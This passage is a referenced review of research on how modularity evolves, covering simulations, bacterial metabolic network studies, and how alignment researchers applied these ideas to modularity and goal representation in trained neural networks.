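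Modules can also evolve with neither pressure. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, changed only how mutation works. Most simulations add a random number to a connection's strength, but theirs multiplied the strength by a random number. They consider this a better description of real mutations. Multiplication leaves weak connections weak, so on the line a + b = 1, populations gather near the ends, where one entry is close to zero, instead of spreading out. With a constant modular goal, this was enough to produce modular matrices, as long as selection was not too strict. Alon was a co-author, so two of the leading proponents of changing environments had found ways to evolve modules without them.

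### Evidence from bacteria

In *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (2007), Parter, Kashtan and Alon tested the predicted link between variable habitats and modularity in 117 species of bacteria. In a metabolic network, the nodes are chemicals in the cell and the links are reactions between them. The researchers ranked the bacteria in six classes by how variable their habitats are, from those that depend on a host to those that live in soil. Qm tended to be higher in bacteria from more variable habitats, with a correlation of 0.63.

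They use two related bacteria to illustrate how modularity might be lost. *E. coli*, which moves between its host and the outside world, makes the amino acid histidine and compounds called purines by separate pathways, and can use one without the other. *Buchnera* lives inside aphids and constantly supplies them with amino acids. In *Buchnera*, the purine pathway can rely on a by-product of histidine production, and the two pathways have partly merged.

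Species in variable habitats also tend to have larger metabolic networks. When Parter and colleagues removed the effect of size statistically, the correlation fell to 0.24, but it was 0.59 when they reduced all the networks to 60 nodes. The habitat classes were also uneven, with 35 host-dependent species and only three from soil. Much of the trend therefore depends on the contrast between host-dependent bacteria and the rest.

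Zhou and Nakhleh (2012), in *Convergent evolution of modularity in metabolic networks through different community structures*, found a similar trend in 806 microbes, but the number of enzymes followed it too. When they compared species with similar numbers of enzymes, habitat had a significant effect in only 4 of 16 groups. Chance would produce about one such group, but the result still suggests that network size explains most of the original pattern.

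Takemoto (2013), in *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?*, weakened the case further by reanalysing 115 of the original species with an updated database of reactions. The correlation between habitat variability and modularity was −0.03, whereas the same method gave 0.31 with an older version of the database. The updates added most to the networks of host-dependent bacteria, while modularity scores fell most in species from variable habitats. The original result may therefore owe much to gaps in what biochemists knew at the time.

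Studies of other organisms have not supported a link between habitat variability and metabolic network modularity. Takemoto and Borjigin (2011), in *Metabolic Network Modularity in Archaea Depends on Growth Conditions*, found no such link in archaea, which are single-celled organisms, but archaeal habitats vary so little that this is a weak test. Takemoto (2015), in *Habitat variability does not generally promote metabolic network modularity*, concluded against a link in flies and mammals. Takemoto does not rule out an effect of habitat, and thinks the six habitat classes may be a poor measure of how much conditions vary.

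Even a reliable correlation would not establish the cause. Zhou and Nakhleh note that modular species may be better at colonising varied habitats. In *Environmental versatility promotes modularity in genome-scale metabolic networks*, Samal, Wagner and Martin (2011) sampled random metabolic networks that could sustain life on a given number of carbon sources, up to 89. Networks that could live on more sources were more modular, although nothing in the sampling favored fast adaptation. Modularity can thus be a by-product of being able to live in many environments. But versatility may not fully explain modularity, since the metabolism of *E. coli* was significantly more modular than even the most versatile networks in the sample.

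## Use in arguments about trained neural networks

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, took up the link between changing environments and modules because it might help them understand neural networks. An artificial neural network learns by adjusting its parameters, mostly the strengths of the connections between simple units, and a large network has too many parameters to understand one by one. If training produced networks made of parts with separate functions, researchers could study one part at a time. They might even find that a network's goal has its own module, which they could inspect and control.

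In 2022 a team at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research program, sketched how that might help. Developers would train an AI while it was still too weak to do harm, find the parameters that represent its goal, freeze them, and then train the rest until the AI was much more capable. The team doubted this would work, because further training could build a new goal elsewhere in the network and leave the frozen one unused. To prevent that, developers would need to know what training selects for.

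### From a textbook to a research program

The idea reached the field through John Wentworth's post *Evolution of Modularity* (2019), which draws on a chapter of Uri Alon's textbook *An Introduction to Systems Biology*. Wentworth asked why living things are modular when the products of simulated evolution usually aren't, and gave Kashtan and Alon's answer, that the goals in nature keep changing but share subgoals. In one of the textbook's examples, bacteria pursue and avoid different chemicals in different combinations, and they have separate parts for sensing, processing and movement. In another, the ribosome, which builds proteins, does a job that hardly varies, and most of its pieces have no obvious function of their own.

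Wentworth concluded that "modularity in the system evolves to match modularity in the environment". This is broader than the simulations support, because it leaves out environmental change. Kashtan and Alon's constant goals were as modular as their alternating ones, but the circuits that evolved under constant goals were still non-modular. Wentworth also reported seeing no quantitative evidence that the model is realistic for biology. Biologists had looked for such evidence in bacteria, and the later studies had mostly weakened the case.

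In *Selection Theorems* (2021), Wentworth proposed a research program around selection theorems, which describe the internal structure that selection or training favors in some class of environments. Modularity seemed promising because simulations had already produced it and Wentworth knew of no general theorem to explain it. Such a theorem might lead to others about whether successful agents have separate parts for goals, knowledge of the world and planning.

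A reader who reviewed Wentworth's 2021 post compared the research program to the theory of algorithms. Any method that sorts a list of n items by comparing pairs needs, in the worst case, a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as n log n, whatever computer runs it. A selection theorem might likewise hold for AI systems that nobody has designed yet. But the reviewer also thought the program relied too heavily on the concept of an agent, which may not fit a language model trained only to predict text.

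The 2002 simulation does not appear to have influenced these arguments. *Evolution of Modularity* does not mention it, and the Safety Camp team also started from Kashtan and Alon. The team did discuss the 2013 work on connection costs, so some alignment researchers knew of Lipson's later explanation, but apparently not the earlier one. Gardner and Zuidema's objection to counting zeros therefore has little bearing on the alignment arguments, which depend much more on whether Kashtan and Alon's results hold up.

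### A definition and a failed replication

Wentworth mentored the Safety Camp team. According to *Selection Theorems: Modularity*, the team's series of posts about its work, the project continued after the camp with outside funding.

The team first defined a modular change of goal, which it thought earlier researchers had recognized only by intuition. Suppose training switches between two loss functions, L1 and L2, which measure a network's errors. The switch is modular if some network N1 does well on L1, some network N2 does well on L2, and the two have identical parameters except inside a single submodule. In the retina task, for instance, N1 and N2 could share their detectors for left and right objects and differ only in the few connections that combine the two answers with AND or OR.

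A reader pointed out a flaw in this definition. If a task needs only a tenth of a network's parameters, N1 and N2 can differ completely in that tenth and match in the unused nine tenths, so almost any pair of goals counts as modular. The team agreed. A better definition would require the shared parameters to contribute to performing the tasks.

It argues that modular changes should favor modular networks because they have fewer parameters to search after each change. If a modular network has 1,000 parameters and the module that has to change contains 100 of them, only those 100 need new values. A non-modular network of the same size might need new values for nearly all 1,000. The modular network has a tenth as many dimensions to search, so it should adapt much faster. Lipson and colleagues' matrices illustrate the same idea on a small scale, since those with fewer connections needed fewer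 repairs.

But the training process has no signal that identifies which 100 parameters to change, as one of the team pointed out while discussing another hypothesis. Training responds to overall performance, so if one module works and another fails, it may well alter both. The argument also doesn't rule out a tangled network that happens to need even fewer changes for one particular switch. The team wished it had considered this possibility sooner.

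The team then tried to replicate Kashtan and Alon's retina experiment and mostly failed. Its networks were tangled whether the goal alternated or stayed the same, across a range of mutation rates, population sizes and selection methods. The team used a simpler way of choosing parents than the original experiment. It argued, reasonably, that a general effect should persist despite small changes like this, but a detail of the set-up could still have caused the failure. In June 2022, about two months after first reporting the failure, the team still had no successful replication. It had not attempted the logic-circuit experiment and invited others to try it, adding that Kashtan still had the original code and was willing to share it.

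Clune and colleagues' modular networks had adapted quickly to a change of goal they had never encountered, which suggested an explanation. Repeating a single switch may instead reward networks fine-tuned to that switch, and the best of these could be non-modular. This would account for the team's own networks, but it makes Kashtan and Alon's 2005 result harder to explain, since they also repeated one switch and did get modules. It also fits poorly with the circuits of Parter and colleagues, which adapted quickly to new combinations of familiar subgoals. The team acknowledged the simpler possibility that its program could not find modular solutions under any conditions.

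### Goals that never repeat

If repetition was the problem, the remedy was to draw goals at random, without repeats, from a large set of goals that share the same subgoals. The team does not appear to have published a test of this proposal, but a reader tried a small version.

The reader trained networks on images of two handwritten digits, x and y, side by side. In one condition, the network had to report x + y throughout training. In the other, it had to report ax + by, where a and b were non-zero whole numbers from −8 to 8 that changed after every ten passes through the data. Training lasted 100 passes, and a and b were both 1 in the last ten, so both conditions ended on the same task. The reader then replaced one digit and measured how much the network's internal activity changed relative to its size. This change should be smaller in a network that handles the digits separately. Over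 about four runs of each condition, it averaged about 0.68 with the fixed goal and 0.55 with the changing one.

That is some evidence for an effect, though the reader was not satisfied with the measure, which would also fall if the network became less sensitive to its input in general. The task has a further weakness. A network whose last hidden layer holds x and y in separate units can produce any of the goals, but so can one that holds x + y and x − y, because

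ax + by = ½(a + b)(x + y) + ½(a − b)(x − y)

When a and b both change, the separated and mixed networks each generally have to learn two new connection strengths. The changing goal therefore favors networks that keep information about both digits, but not networks that represent them separately. Changing only a or only b would be a better test, because the separated network would then need one new strength while the mixed one would still need two. In the 2002 model, too, modularity helped only when the environment changed one feature at a time.

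Another reader doubted that recurring conditions would produce this kind of modularity. If a soil microbe lives for a week, some generations are born in summer and others in winter. Its lineage could evolve afresh every season, but it could also evolve a season sensor that turns on the right behavior, and then it would not need to evolve further.

The team replied that this case was closer to the theory of Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, in which selection for several overlapping patterns of gene activity produces modules. The microbe would have both behaviors ready, with most of their machinery in common, and the conditions at birth would determine which one it used. That may be right, but then faster evolution after each change would no longer explain why modules spread, because the microbe does not need to evolve after each change. The distinction matters for AI because the retina networks had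 no input that indicated the current goal, so they could not have evolved a sensor for it, whereas a language model's input usually includes its instructions.

### What good performance requires

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved a selection theorem about modularity that does not require the goal to change. The agent in the theorem cannot see the whole state of its surroundings and has to rely on a memory of what it has observed and done. It faces a series of tests, each specifying some actions and a possible outcome, and bets on whether the outcome will follow.

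Regret measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible betting. If V is its chance of winning and V* is the highest chance available, then

regret = 1 − V/V*

Suppose the better bet wins 90% of the time, the other wins 10% of the time, and the agent chooses the better one 80% of the time. The agent's chance of winning is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so its regret is 1 − 0.74/0.9, or about 0.18.

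The result on modularity, Corollary 3, assumes that the tests fall into separate blocks, and that block i makes up a share pᵢ of them. It also assumes pairs of histories that end with the same observation but call for opposite bets on some tests in each block. These bets must not be close calls: the outcome has a probability of at least ½ + γ after one history and at most ½ − γ after the other, for some γ between 0 and ½. Finally, the agent's bets may depend on its history only through its memory. Under these assumptions,

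qᵢ ≤ 2 × (average regret) / (pᵢ × c), where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ)

Here qᵢ is the probability that two random histories require opposite bets on a random test from block i and leave the agent with the same memory.

The proof uses the fact that an agent with the same memory after both histories must bet "yes" with the same probability after each. Since "yes" is right in one case and wrong in the other, the agent bets wrongly half the time on average. Betting wrongly with probability 1 adds at least c to the regret, so these cases add at least c/2 on average, and an agent with low regret cannot have many of them. Dividing by pᵢ allows for all the regret coming from one block.

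With γ = 0.4, c is about 0.89. If two blocks are equally common and the average regret is 0.01, memory can fail to separate the histories in at most 4.5% of draws from either block. Good average performance guarantees little about rare tasks, because the limit rises to about 22% for a block that makes up a tenth of the tests, and the formula gives no limit for one that makes up a hundredth.

Nayebi calls this informational modularity. The term refers to separation in what a system's memory must distinguish and does not imply separate physical parts. For example, a robot might face one block of tests about whether a door is locked and another about whether its battery is low. To do well on both, the robot has to distinguish all four combinations in its memory. It could use one memory cell for the door and another for the battery, or one for the door and another for whether exactly one of the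 two conditions holds. Both memories satisfy the corollary, although in the second, no single cell records the state of the battery.

A memory that stored the robot's entire history in scrambled form would also satisfy the corollary. The corollary is the same kind of result as Nayebi's general theorem about memory, applied to each block in turn. It requires certain distinctions to be present but doesn't require anything to be absent. The 2002 claim is very different, because Lipson and colleagues looked for absences, in the form of zeros in a matrix.

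Even a stronger result in the same paper doesn't determine how a system is wired. It applies to agents that make only the distinctions the tests require, and shows that the memories of any two such agents with vanishing regret must match, but only up to a reversible recoding. The robot's two memories, for example, are recodings of each other. The theorem gives reason to expect a capable system to contain the information relevant to a goal, but no reason to expect that information to be in a separate module.

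The theorem also does not involve change over time. The rate of environmental change was the main variable in the 2002 simulation, whereas Nayebi draws tests from a fixed mixture. The agent must perform well, but it need not have evolved or been trained in any particular way. Nayebi cites Wentworth's 2021 post but neither Kashtan and Alon nor the 2002 simulation.

### Training on mixed data

Most modern networks learn by gradient training, in which each step adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the network's errors on a small random batch of examples. The batches differ, but the mixture they come from usually stays the same for long periods. If the mixture contains distinct kinds of task and the network does well on all of them, its situation resembles the one in Nayebi's corollary.

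Training a network on a mixture of tasks is less like evolving a population under changing goals. When the input shows which task applies, one set of parameters can serve for all the tasks, so the network does not have to readapt when the task changes. The changes from batch to batch do resemble very fast switching between goals, but in the matrix model of Kashtan and colleagues, such switching produced modules only when the goals shared a modular solution. Ordinary gradient training also updates a single network, so there is no selection among competing lineages for faster recovery after a change.

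Developers change what a network is trained to do when they take a model trained to predict text and train it further to follow instructions. But this happens only a few times, and nothing in the earlier training rewards the network for being easy to change later. The pressure that Lipson and colleagues proposed depends on repeated changes and on selection of the systems that recover from them.

Wentworth suggested another route to modules that would apply to gradient training. Training tends to find broad solutions, where small changes to the parameters do little harm, and modular solutions might be broader because changes inside a module need not disturb the rest. To support this, Wentworth used the determinant of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For two parameters it is

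f₁₁f₂₂ − f₁₂²

where f₁₂ measures how strongly the parameters interact. Less interaction gives a larger determinant, which Wentworth took to mean a broader solution. A reader pointed out that a larger determinant means a narrower one, and Wentworth conceded a likely sign error. If f₁₁ and f₂₂ are both 2, raising f₁₂ from 0 to 1 lowers the determinant from 4 to 3 and makes the region of low loss about 15% larger. So if the curvature along each parameter stays fixed, interaction broadens the solution.

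The conclusion could still be true for other reasons. The Safety Camp team reported that modular solutions seemed broader in its small experiments on the retina task, though it gave no figures and asked others to repeat the test.

### Looking for modules in trained networks

To apply Q to a neural network, researchers must turn the network into a graph, usually by treating strong connections as strong links. The team thought this could mislead, because two strong connections may always cancel each other out. Comparing the activity of different parts can also mislead. Suppose one part of a network counts the ducks in a picture and another part, not connected to the first, counts the shadows. If ducks cast many of the shadows, the activity of the two parts will be correlated even though neither affects the other.

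To avoid this, the team proposed setting the activity of one part to values that are normal for it but unrelated to the current input, and recording how much another part responds. When the team described this method, they had tried it only on a thought experiment about coin tosses.

Whether a trained network appears modular can depend on the measure used. Daniel Filan and colleagues reported that some networks show modular structure after ordinary training. According to Filan, when they repeated the experiments with a different measure, they found no more modularity than chance would produce.

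There is better evidence that a connection cost can produce modules under gradient training. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to train small networks to control an agent on a grid. In one task, the agent had to reach the correct one of two keys. In another, it had to reach a target while avoiding three moving obstacles. The third task was a three-dimensional version of the obstacle task. Each network had two hidden layers of 32 units.

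Training penalized each connection according to its strength and length, with stronger and longer connections penalized more, and the program periodically moved units to shorten their connections. The penalty was logarithmic in strength, so if length is ignored, two connections of strength 1 add 2 × log 2, or about 1.39, while a single connection of strength 2 adds log 3, or about 1.10. The penalty therefore favors concentrating an effect in few connections, unlike the squared penalty in the matrix model of Kashtan and colleagues.

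As Soligo and colleagues raised the penalty, the networks divided into modules that each controlled movement along one axis. The modules eventually became fully independent in the obstacle tasks, but in the key task they still shared the input that identified the correct key, which both needed.

| Result at the cost where modules emerged | Two-dimensional obstacles | Three-dimensional obstacles | Two keys |
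|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in success rate | 11.4% | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| Reduction in number of parameters | 90.5% | 96.5% | 89% |

Soligo and colleagues tested what each module did by disabling the modules one at a time, setting all of a module's parameters to −50. In a three-dimensional network, disabling one module cut forward and backward moves by 83%. In a network for the key task, disabling one module cut up and down moves by 95%. The separation was less complete with a lower connection cost. Disabling one module cut vertical moves by 91%, but disabling the other cut horizontal moves by only 42%. These tests are more convincing than a modularity score alone, because the method for finding modules relies partly on correlated activity and so could group units that do not affect each other.

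The loss of performance matters for safety as well as efficiency. At high connection costs, the networks in the obstacle tasks relied more on the target's position and less on the obstacles' positions. A network can therefore become easier to interpret partly by ignoring information it should use.

The goal in each task stayed the same throughout training, so the modules did not come from changing goals. The experiment extends Clune and colleagues' explanation to gradient training, but only in very small networks and with a penalty that the experimenters added.
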